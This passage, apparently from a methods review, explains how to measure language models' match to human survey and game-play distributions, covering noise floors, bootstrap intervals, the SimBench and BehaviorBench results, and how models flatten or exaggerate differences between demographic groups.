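The formula breaks down when people are evenly or almost evenly divided. If they split 52–48 and the model predicts 55–45, the model is off by 3 points and the uniform guess by 2, so the model scores −50. At an exact 50–50 split, the score is undefined. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.335, the 55–45 prediction scores 91. However, the score then depends on the other questions in the dataset. An error of 0.15 scores 70 if the uniform guess is off by 0.5 on average, but 25 if it is off by 0.2.

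Hu and colleagues chose the uniform guess because it requires no knowledge of people and works with any number of options, but it is easy to beat when most people agree. In its noodle-buying experiment, *Beyond Averages* also uses a baseline that pools the human answers from all 12 promotions and predicts the same distribution for each. On whether people bought anything, the uniform guess had a distributional error of 0.209 and the pooled baseline 0.001. A model with an error of 0.05 would therefore do much better than the uniform guess but much worse than the pooled baseline. Yet the pooled baseline contains no information on how promotions change behaviour, and its correlation with the human pattern across promotions was zero. Its error was low mostly because the share of buyers varied so little between promotions.

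A tougher test for a model told to answer as a particular kind of person is to compare it with a table of how demographically similar people answered. Chen and colleagues built such a table from half of their respondents and tested it on others. They scored the model and the table by log-loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability given to each person's actual answer. In the General Social Survey, Claude Haiku 4.5's log-loss was 0.84, slightly worse than the table's 0.81, even though the model's pooled percentages came very close to the human ones. The table has a large advantage because it uses real answers to the same question. A researcher who has those answers may not need a simulation, but the table still shows how much can be predicted from demographics alone.

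### Weights and the choice of questions

The human percentages are also estimates. Surveys usually reach some groups more easily than others, so pollsters give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. The effect on a comparison depends on the survey. In Chen and colleagues' two surveys, weighting changed the human distributions by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.0003 on average, about as much as moving from a 50–50 split to 52–48. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with answers from Pew's American Trends Panel, where weighting changed the results by an average total variation distance of 0.029 for the whole population and 0.053 for groups defined by two traits. These changes were much smaller than the models' errors, but large enough to affect a comparison between two good models.

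Weighting makes the estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted respondents can shift the result. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) gives the approximation pollsters use for the design effect, 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. In the Pew data the design effect averaged 1.8 to 2.0, so 100 respondents gave about as much information as 50 to 56 unweighted ones.

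The choice of questions can change a result more than the weights do. For its tests on demographic groups, SimBench uses the questions on which the groups differed most. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can tell groups apart, but Hu and colleagues note that it probably overstates how much worse models do on groups than on the general population. Czolgowski and Iyasele used a single question, chosen because countries differed so much on it. The average rating of God's importance was 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States. Their distances apply to that question and should not be treated as a measure of a model's cultural fit in general.

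### The noise floor

If a model knew the true distribution in a population exactly, it would still not match a sample of 100 people from it. The average distance that remains is the noise floor. Rennard and Xypolopoulos derive it for total variation in three steps. As with repeated calls to a model, the sample share of answer k has a standard error of √(p(k)(1 − p(k))/n), where p(k) is now the true share and n the number of respondents. The average size of a normally distributed deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Adding up the answers and halving the sum gives

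E[TV] ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) Σ √(p(k)(1 − p(k)))

On an evenly split yes/no question with n respondents, a perfect model would score 0.4/√n on average, or 0.04 with 100 respondents and 0.10 with 15. This average rises with more answer options. If the shares in the five-point example came from 20 people (2, 4, 8, 4 and 2 of them), a perfect model would score about 0.17 on average, so Models A and B, at 0.2, would be barely distinguishable from perfect.

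The same reasoning works for the Wasserstein distance, with cumulative shares in place of p(k) and no factor of ½. With 20 people the floor is 0.27 steps. Model A's distance of 0.2 is below the floor and Model B's 0.6 is more than twice the floor, so 20 respondents would be enough to cast serious doubt on Model B but not on Model A.

Researchers can also measure the floor without a formula by splitting the human respondents at random into two halves and calculating the distance between them. This distance is twice the floor for the full sample. Halving the sample raises the noise by a factor of √2, and comparing two noisy halves with each other, instead of one sample with the truth, raises it by another √2. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found distances between halves of 0.079, 0.120 and 0.147 for groups defined by one, two and three traits, within about 2% of the formula's prediction, so the floors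 are about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269, far too large to be sampling noise.

Ignoring the noise floor can produce false findings about small groups. In the raw results, models seemed to do worst on unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, for whom the average error was 0.277. But the survey included few Republican atheists, and the expected noise for them was 0.099. Subtracting it leaves 0.178, which is less than the error for a typical group. Among groups with at least 100 respondents, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no clear relationship between how unusual a combination was and how badly the model did.

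Subtracting the floor is only a rough correction. It removes too much when the model's true error is large, because random errors then partly cancel and add less to the distance than the floor. Squared differences allow a cleaner correction because, on average, the sum of squared gaps between a sample and a fixed model distribution exceeds the true sum by Σ p(k)(1 − p(k))/n, which a researcher can estimate and subtract.

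Averaging over many questions gives a more precise estimate of the average error but does not lower the floor. A perfect model tested on 1,000 evenly split yes/no questions with 15 respondents each would still have an average error of about 0.10. The minimum in some SimBench datasets is 10 respondents per question, which puts the floor for an even split at 0.13. Each further condition leaves fewer respondents and raises the floor, for example when a researcher studying auctions compares only bidders who place the same value on the item.

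Splitting the sample works for other statistics too, but a model can exceed the agreement between the halves. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its respondents 1,000 times and correlated rankings of the questions between the halves. On a ranking that involved ideology, the halves correlated at 0.35 with each other, while one fine-tuned model correlated at 0.47 with a half. This can happen because the model's prediction, unlike each half, contains no sampling noise. If r is the correlation between halves, the full sample has a reliability of about 2r/(1 + r), and a noise-free prediction can correlate with it at most at the square root of that, which is 0.72 for r = 0.35.

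### Intervals from resampling

The noise floor indicates what a perfect model would score. To estimate how precisely a study has measured an imperfect model's distance, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which simulates repeating the survey. A program draws n respondents at random with replacement from the original n, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the human distribution and its distance from the model. It repeats this whole process perhaps 1,000 times, and the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the distances serves as a 95% interval.

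Czolgowski and Iyasele computed an interval for the distance in each of their 63 demographic groups. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of around 10 people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. They ranked the groups by the lower end of the interval to find those a model represented worst, which made it less likely that a small group would top the list by chance.

They treated the model's distribution as fixed, although it came from 100 replies and another 100 would have given a somewhat different one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) instead resampled the model's answers, drawing repeatedly from 500 simulated answers per question. When both distributions are sampled, a complete interval requires resampling both. When a model writes out percentages, there are no individual answers to resample, so the researcher has to repeat the request. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's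 tests, GPT-4o-mini's percentages for the same group and question differed between runs by an average total variation distance of 0.119. The average error over all groups and questions hardly changed from run to run, but a single reply about a single group was unreliable.

The unit to resample depends on the claim. If the same people answered several questions, their answers are not independent, and the program should draw people, with all their answers, instead of single answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos drew whole survey waves, because the questions in a wave share respondents and a date. To compare a model with a baseline, Chen and colleagues scored both on the same resampled answers and calculated an interval for the difference. On the General Social Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.1 percentage points less accurate than their demographic table, effectively a tie, since the interval from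 −2.8 to +2.2 points includes zero. Llama 3.1 8B was 9.3 points less accurate, with an interval from −12.0 to −6.7 that excludes zero.

Researchers should compare a measured distance with the noise floor, even if they also report an interval from resampling. Distances cannot be negative, so noise pushes them up, and each resample adds noise to what the original sample already had. Even for a perfect model, nearly every resample would give a distance above zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a mismatch.

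Neither method detects an error that affects all respondents alike. The Pew answers that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used date from 2017 to 2021, and their prompts did not specify a year. Some of the measured error may therefore come from changes in public opinion since the surveys, and surveying more people then would not have reduced it.

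## What the benchmarks have found

SimBench and BehaviorBench are the two broadest comparisons of language models with human populations, and neither has found a close match. In BehaviorBench, which includes models from July 2026, the smallest distance between a model and the human data on each task averages 4.6 times what sampling noise in the human data would produce.

### SimBench's datasets and scores

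Hu and colleagues released SimBench in October 2025. They built it by converting 20 datasets of human answers into multiple-choice questions. Depending on the dataset, participants chose between gambles, decided moral dilemmas, stated opinions, described their own personality, rated jokes or answered factual questions. The participants came from more than 130 countries, and eight of the datasets used representative samples.

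The test cases are divided into two splits. The population split has 7,167 cases from all 20 datasets, with at most 500 from each, and the model must predict the answers of a dataset's participants as a whole, such as "Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States". The grouped split has 6,343 cases from five large surveys: OpinionQA, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. In this split, the prompt adds one trait, for example that the people are aged 30 to 49. Post-trained models wrote out percentages for the options, while the researchers read the token probabilities of base models.

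Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 40.80 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, and DeepSeek-R1, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 34.52. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20 and ten did worse than a uniform guess. Claude's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. The score uses only distances from the human distribution, not the distance between the model and the uniform guess, so it cannot support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that Claude's predictions are still closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one.

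The version that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, includes no models released after April 2025, so 40.80 is not an estimate of what current models can do.

Scores differ a lot between datasets. The best models reach about 60 on OpinionQA's survey questions and do worse on datasets where people chose an action, such as the gambles and moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between the values that models express and the actions they choose. But noise in the human data may explain part of the difference for the gambles. An average of 17 people answered each gamble, compared with 5,339 for each OpinionQA question. If 75% of people preferred one gamble and 25% the other, a uniform guess would be off by 0.25. A model that predicted those shares exactly would still be off by about 0.08 from a sample of 17, and would score only about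 66. Small samples can't explain the weak results on the moral dilemmas, where at least 100 people answered each question.

Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training stops models from voicing views it discourages, but they did not test this directly. The explanation is plausible for Machiavellianism but less so for jokes. It also implies that models should do poorly on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, yet GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on one.

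Models were worse at simulating specific groups than the general population. On the same questions, the top models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when the prompt named a group. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. Each group had at least 300 respondents, so sampling noise explains little of these drops, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates them.

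### Size, reasoning and general ability

Larger models generally scored higher, as these results for two open families show.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
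| Llama 3.1 405B | not tested | 28.40 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the parameter count adds roughly the same number of points. Post-trained Llama gains about 5 points per doubling. Other models follow the trend less closely. Post-trained Qwen gained 14 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters but only 7 between 14 and 72 billion. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 tied, and the larger Llama base model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

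The trend also does not hold in at least one other subject. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) ran 12 models through 30 tests of how people think and behave around online security. GPT-4.1-Mini scored 60.96, while the full GPT-4.1 scored only 50.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 63.63, 5 points above the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models were only slightly better than older ones. The paper suggests that more capable models have more trouble imitating the shortcuts and mistakes of ordinary users. Its quality score also rewards coherence, so the numbers are not comparable with SimBench's, but the results are a reason not to pick the biggest model by default.

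Longer reasoning made almost no difference on SimBench. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high moved its score from 27.77 to 28.99, while giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4,000 tokens to think lowered its score from 40.80 to 39.46. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues guess that deliberation makes the simulated people too rational. That would agree with the noodle-buying experiment in *Beyond Averages*, where reasoning prompts also failed to help. However, four comparisons on models from early 2025 are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

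Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. The SimBench paper infers that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving. With only eight models, however, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for the MMLU-Pro correlation and from about −0.34 to 0.89 for the mathematics one. The intervals overlap, so the contrast may be an accident of which models had published scores.

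### Consensus and disagreement

SimBench's most useful result is about where post-training helps. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and measured how divided people were on each question. Their measure was normalised entropy, −Σ p(k) log p(k) / log K for K answer options, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly.

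On questions where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76–24. On more evenly divided questions, the post-trained versions did worse than the base models. The correlation between entropy and the gain was −0.94 when both were averaged over groups of questions, but for individual questions, a regression on entropy, dataset and model explains only 17% of the variation in error.

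Hu and colleagues separated the causes with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. They used the entropy of the model's answers as that variable, and post-training lowered it by 0.11. With other factors held constant, scores rose by 15.6 points per unit of entropy, so the narrower answers lowered the score by about 1.7 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.5 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following and a better grasp of the persona. The net effect was a gain of 4.7 points. These opposing effects explain how post-training can produce the top scores on the leaderboard and still lower scores on questions that divide people.

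The 6.5-point figure mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of how the models were asked, because all the post-trained models wrote percentages and all the base models supplied token probabilities. The way of asking has a large effect. When Hu and colleagues also read token probabilities from post-trained models, many of those models' scores fell far below zero.

The base models' advantage on divided questions also requires less knowledge of people than it seems to. A uniform guess does well on an evenly divided question by definition, and some base models, such as the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with a score of 1.21, were little better than a uniform guess overall. A model that always spreads its probabilities fairly evenly will do well on divided questions and badly on questions where most people agree, even if it can't tell the two kinds apart.

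Why post-training narrows the answers is a separate matter. Hu and colleagues point to the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Pretraining minimises the divergence from the data to the model. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting minimises one in the other direction, from the model q to a target σ, and a model can leave out answers in σ without paying much for it. The target is

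σ(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

On a multiple-choice question, the model's answers probably narrow mainly because the target σ is narrow, not because of the direction of the divergence. Both divergences reach zero when q equals σ, and a language model can represent any distribution over four letters. Suppose the earlier model split 60–40 between two answers, the reward for the first is higher by 1, and β is 0.25. The odds are multiplied by e⁴, from 1.5 to about 82, so the trained model should give the first answer 98.8% of the time. Unless raters' rewards happen to be equal, training a model perfectly on this objective will erase much of the disagreement it started with.

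Centaur, which is Llama 3.1 70B tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54. This is better than the base model but well below the 16.56 of the ordinary post-trained version. Centaur did relatively well on questions where people were divided and poorly on those with a consensus. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the smaller version of Centaur did better than the post-trained Llama, scoring 14.50 compared with −0.15.

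Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled advice from 25 models instead of asking for percentages, and found the same weakness on divided questions. For each everyday dilemma, they compared the share of people who favoured the action showing a given trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, with the share of model replies that did. The difference was largest where people were most divided. When people split evenly, many models differed from them by nearly 50 percentage points, the most possible, because the models' replies hardly varied.

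The difference between models and people shrank as people agreed more, but it did not vanish, and the narrow range of the models' answers can't explain the remainder. Where at least eight of the ten annotators agreed, some frontier models still favored the opposite choice in 15–20% of dilemmas. Where consensus was weakest, smaller models were barely better than chance. In one dilemma, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten annotators said to wait, but Grok 4 said to book. In another, a manager was as frightened of layoffs as the team was. Nine of the ten annotators would have hidden the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

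With ten annotators, some of this consensus is due to chance. If the public is evenly split on a dilemma, at least eight of the ten will take the same side in 11% of samples. All ten will agree in only 0.2% of samples, so noise is unlikely to explain the result for the advice about Iceland.

### BehaviorBench

Huang and colleagues compared 20 models on 12 tasks, nine of which have a human distribution to match. Three of the nine use players' moves in economics games on the MobLab platform, including games about sharing money, trusting a partner and contributing to a common fund. The other six use a public dataset of Big Five personality tests, in which people rate 50 statements about themselves on a five-point scale. In these six tasks, the model predicts a person's answers, personality scores or age from other facts about them. The remaining three of the 12 tasks test skill and knowledge,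 and include questions from an economics contest.

For the main results, the researchers pooled each model's individual predictions and compared them with the human distribution using Wasserstein distance. They also scored most tasks by how close each prediction came to the actual person's answer. The table shows some of the results. Game moves range from 0 to 100, and lower scores are better except for accuracy.

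| Task | Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.6 Sol | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | Wasserstein | 26.7 | 21.3 | 24.9 | 16.9 |
| Next move, given earlier rounds | Mean error | 17.7 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |
| | Wasserstein | 11.5 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| Survey answer, given demographics | Accuracy | 30.7% | 30.5% | 32.4% | 24.7% |
| | Wasserstein | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
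| Survey answer, given the other 49 | Accuracy | 49.0% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 36.1% |
| | Wasserstein | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Age, given personality | Mean error (years) | 9.1 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| | Wasserstein (years) | 3.70 | 1.67 | 7.19 | 5.18 |

Individual accuracy and distributional match diverge most when models are given only a person's demographics. GPT 5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on that task, but its distance from the human distribution was twice that of Centaur, which had the closest match. Centaur's accuracy was not far above the 20% expected from random guessing.

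When the model was given the person's 49 other answers, the two measures no longer conflicted, and Claude Opus 5 was best on both. A likely reason is that the 49 answers distinguish people much better than age and gender, which are weak predictors of whether someone gets stressed easily. With only age and gender, the best guess is nearly the same for everyone, so the pooled guesses bunch together. With the 49 answers, the best guesses differ from person to person, so the pooled guesses spread out without any attempt to make them do so.

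The overall rankings also differ between individual predictions and distributions. Huang and colleagues ranked models by the share of other models they beat on each task, averaged over tasks. Claude Opus 5 ranked first for individuals and third for distributions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second for individuals and first for distributions. Centaur ranked second for distributions but 18th for individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third for individuals but ninth for distributions, and GPT 5.6 Sol ranked fourth for individuals but 11th for distributions.

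General-purpose models lost points mainly because their predictions varied too little. The standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's predictions was on average 0.53 times the human one, compared with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.93 for Centaur. But Opus 5 came closest to the human average, missing it by 0.26 human standard deviations, while Centaur missed it by 0.38.

Results for single games suggest that some models make the same choice every time. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much money to share, 11 of the 20 models had a Wasserstein distance of exactly 25.8, as one would expect if they all always gave the same amount. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two moves, all three Claude models scored 57.0. A model gets this score if it always makes the move that 43% of people made. The uniformity that Taubenfeld and colleagues found across companies' advice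 thus seems to extend to games.

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT 4.1, from April 2025, had a smaller distance than GPT 5.6 Sol on six of the nine tasks, and its distance of 6.9 for the next move in a repeated game was the smallest of any model. SimBench's 2025 ranking is out of date, but newer models may not have closed the remaining gap.

Huang and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the distance for each task to see how much improvement is possible. The bound is the average distance between the human answers and bootstrap resamples of them. For age, the bound was 0.42 years and the best model's distance was 1.67 years. For personality scores predicted from demographics, the bound was 0.65 points and the best distance was 3.23 points. The 4.6 mentioned above is the average ratio of the best distance to the bound over the nine tasks.

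This bound is a little too strict for models that also produce individual answers, because those answers add sampling noise. If the two samples are equally large, the noise in the comparison is about √2 times the bound, and the ratio falls from 4.6 to roughly 3.3. Most of the error still comes from the models.

Huang and colleagues also build models of human behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, their own Be.FM-1.5 ranked first on distributions. They had tuned it on the same kinds of tasks and data as the benchmark, though on different people. This tuning gave it an advantage over general-purpose models, and Huang and colleagues had also chosen the tests. The revised paper leaves Be.FM-1.5 off the leaderboard and reports the tuning as a separate experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro now ranks first on distributions, followed by Centaur, which another team built.

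### How far to trust an average

A benchmark's overall score depends primarily on its mix of datasets. SimBench's score mostly measures how well a model predicts answers to attitude surveys, because five general surveys supply 8,843 of its 13,510 test cases, about two thirds. The models also do best on surveys. The conspiracy questionnaire supplies 45 cases and the authoritarianism questionnaire supplies 22, so a model could fail on both without a visible change in its average.

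Success on questionnaires may also be a poor guide to conduct. Taubenfeld and colleagues had models rate themselves on statements from the psychological questionnaires that their dilemmas were based on. Every model placed itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but on dilemmas that divided people, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The models were not asked to simulate a population, but researchers who want to simulate decisions should still be wary of validating a model on self-descriptions.

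BehaviorBench averages each model's ranks, so a win counts the same whether the margin is large or tiny, and adding or removing a few competitors can change the order. Changing the elicitation method changes the order more. When Huang and colleagues asked 17 of the models to state the percentages instead of sampling individual predictions, GPT 5.6 Sol had the second-best average rank, after Claude Opus 5, and Centaur came last. The average ranks from the two methods had a correlation of 0.51. A claim that one model matches human populations better than another is therefore incomplete without the elicitation method. SimBench's comparisons between base and post-trained models are especially hard to interpret because they used a different method for each.

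Models may also have memorised some of the results, though Hu and colleagues think this matters little. They argue that most of their data sits in academic archives, in statistical file formats that web crawlers do not read as text, and that predicting how a subgroup answered requires more than having seen individual records. They add that the best models score only about 60 on OpinionQA, the dataset most likely to be in the training data, and that scores rise steadily with model size.

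These arguments rule out wholesale copying, but the models could still partly recall survey results, because pollsters publish headline percentages, often with breakdowns by party and age, in ordinary web articles. Larger models also memorise more of their training data, so memorisation would also produce improvement with size. Neither benchmark uses only human data collected after the models were trained. The findings of Ahnert and colleagues on Germany's 2025 election are better evidence against memorisation.

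Results also depend on who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. SimBench uses the official English version of every question, even where people answered in another language. This keeps a model's skill in other languages from affecting its score, but doesn't test whether the model would give the same distribution in the respondents' language. BehaviorBench's personality data comes from people with a median age of 22, so a close match to them doesn't show that a model matches the adult population of any country.

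SimBench also consists of self-contained questions with a fixed list of answers. Hu and colleagues left out well-known experiments with complicated treatment conditions, and they rejected the MobLab games because these had too few questions and too little demographic detail. BehaviorBench covers some of what SimBench omits by including repeated games, where people react to earlier rounds.

The benchmarks are still useful for narrower choices. Someone who wants rough percentages for a survey of political attitudes can check SimBench's scores on similar surveys, and will do better with a large post-trained model than a small one. Neither ranking is much help for simulating an auction, because neither SimBench nor BehaviorBench's games include auctions. Their scores therefore don't show whether a model's bids depend on the item's value the way people's bids do.

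## Checking subgroups, and what averages over them hide

BehaviorBench's distances and SimBench's population scores come from pooled comparisons, which merge everyone's answers into one distribution before measuring how far the model is from people. A model can do well on these and still be wrong about every group. Finding these errors requires measuring the distance for each group separately and summarising the results sensibly.

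### Pooled, average and worst-group distances

Suppose a population divides into non-overlapping groups, and group g makes up a share w(g) of the population. A share p(k|g) of the group's real members and a share q(k|g) of its simulated members give answer k. The total variation distance within the group is TV(g) = ½ Σ_k |p(k|g) − q(k|g)|. The group-average distance is the mean of these distances, and the worst-group distance is the largest.

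The pooled distance can never exceed the group average, provided that both use the population shares as weights:

pooled distance = ½ Σ_k |Σ_g w(g) [p(k|g) − q(k|g)]|

≤ Σ_g w(g) ½ Σ_k |p(k|g) − q(k|g)| = Σ_g w(g) TV(g)

The second line follows because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. A model that matches every group must therefore match the pool. The converse can fail because errors of opposite sign cancel in the first line but not in the second. The two distances are equal only if, for each answer, the model errs in the same direction in every group.

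The proof assumes that the simulated population contains the groups in their true proportions. But even a sample with exactly the right mix of sex, age and region gives biased estimates if the answers within those groups are wrong, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out.

The choice of weights can change the average across groups a lot. Suppose the distance between model and human answers is 0.02 in a group that makes up 90% of the population and 0.40 in the remaining 10%. The average is 0.058 with population weights and 0.21 if both groups count equally. Population weights are better for judging errors in a national estimate, and equal weights suit a study of whether a model serves groups equally well. Neither average shows the 0.40 distance in the smaller group, so the worst-group distance should be reported with them.

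Weighting the groups equally also invalidates the guarantee in the proof. If the error is 0.40 in the large group and 0.02 in the small one, the unweighted average is still 0.21, but the pooled distance can be as high as 0.362. A low score on Meister and colleagues' benchmark therefore does not guarantee a low pooled distance, because the score weights its groups equally and the groups overlap, since the same respondent can be a woman and a Democrat.

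### Flattening and exaggeration

In this example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size answer yes. Each model in the table correctly predicts that half of the whole population answers yes. The reversing model comes from Wu and Bodhwani's example.

| | Yes in group 1 | Yes in group 2 | Pooled distance | Distance in each group | Between-group share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
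| People | 80% | 20% | | | 36% |
| Flattening model | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Exaggerating model | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Reversing model | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 | 36% |

The last column shows how much of the variance in answers is associated with group membership. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the total variance among people is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.3 away from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the variance among people. A model flattens the differences between groups if its share is lower than this and exaggerates them if its share is higher.

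A distance alone doesn't show which of these errors a model makes, and the consequences differ. A campaign that relied on the flattening model would see no reason to treat the two groups differently, while one that relied on the exaggerating model would ignore the fifth of each group that disagrees with the rest. The variance share doesn't reveal every error either, since the reversing model gets it exactly right.

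### Do models overstate the role of demographics?

Chen and colleagues tested this by subtracting the human between-group share of variance from the model's, and called the result a stereotyping index. It was positive for nearly every model and prompt. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variance in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain 1.5% of the variance among people and up to 67% in a model's answers. The share of real respondents with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges from 13% to 24% across political groups, so a simulation suggests a political divide that barely exists.

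Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for percentages greatly improved its pooled match but did not solve the problem. Its median index was 0.059 with percentages and 0.048 with single answers. A more capable model did not help either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompt for percentages, had a median index of 0.104.

The typical index is less convincing than the extreme cases because small samples inflate it. If n people in G groups answer at random, the between-group share still averages (G − 1)/(n − 1), which is about 6% for 100 people in seven political categories. Chen and colleagues calculated the human share from the full survey, where this bias is negligible, and the models' share from about 100 simulated people per question. A median index of 0.05 or 0.10 could therefore partly reflect this bias, which bootstrap intervals do not correct.

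The same problem affects their test of how a marketing or policy team would use the results, which was to find the group with the largest share of people at the high end of each answer scale. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers, they picked the wrong group in 50% of cases on the General Social Survey and 72% on the World Values Survey, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 to 2.5 times the human gap. But if half the members of each of seven groups gave high answers, and a researcher sampled 14 people from each, the highest and lowest groups would still differ by about 36 percentage points on average by chance. Human samples of the same size would have been a fairer comparison. Chance cannot explain the largest errors, though. Views on whether government should provide for everyone differ by less than 5 points across education levels among real people, but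 by 74 points in the model's answers.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, which compares simulated people with equally large human samples. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three US surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance among the simulated people as among the real ones, whereas the share it explained differed between two human samples by a factor of at most 1.2.

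Even a model that knew the right percentages would exaggerate group differences if it gave everyone their group's most likely answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, group membership explains 4% of the variance in people's answers but 100% of the variance in the model's. This cannot be the whole explanation for the results of Bang and colleagues, because they drew answers at random from the token probabilities of their two open models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and party still explained 2.5 to 4.3 times the human share of variance. The figure of 7.6 is for GPT-6.1-Sol, which had to answer every question for a persona in one reply. Its gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times the human gap, and the standard deviation of its answers within a party was 0.41 times the human one.

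*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which studied simulated copies of particular people, found a similar pattern in one policy area. Conservatism correlated more strongly with opposition to regulation among the copies than among the people they imitated.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, seem to contradict all this. They divided World Values Survey respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and measured the distance between the answers of every pair of groups. In 43 of 52 tests of models without extra tuning, the typical distance was smaller than among people. Every test on happiness and political ideology showed this compression. The nine exceptions all concerned religious attendance or trust in other people.

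The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Suppose two human groups average 4 and 6 on a scale, each with a standard deviation of 2. Group membership then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance. If a model's groups average 4.5 and 5.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, they are only half as far apart, but membership explains 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 50%, of the variance. This model would count as compressed in *Population Fidelity* and as stereotyping in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Studies should therefore report the gap between groups and the spread within them separately.

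Sampling noise also pushes the two results in opposite directions. The human groups in *Population Fidelity* averaged about 39 respondents on the happiness question. On an evenly divided yes/no question, two samples of 39 from the same population differ by 9 percentage points on average, so noise makes the human groups look further apart than they are. The subject also matters, because American parties organise political opinion and training data contains a great deal about what each party thinks, whereas groups defined by marital status or employment have no comparable set of shared positions. This evidence gives researchers reason to expect exaggeration when they simulate American partisans on political issues, but not to assume it elsewhere.

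### Differences between the wrong groups

A model can produce the right amount of variation but assign it to the wrong groups. da Silva and colleagues measure this with a structure score, the rank correlation between human and model distances across all pairs of groups, with negative values set to zero. The median score over 164 tests was 0.06, where 1 is perfect. Noise in the human distances would lower even a perfect model's score, so 0.06 probably overstates the failure. But predicting the average human distribution for every group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 tests.

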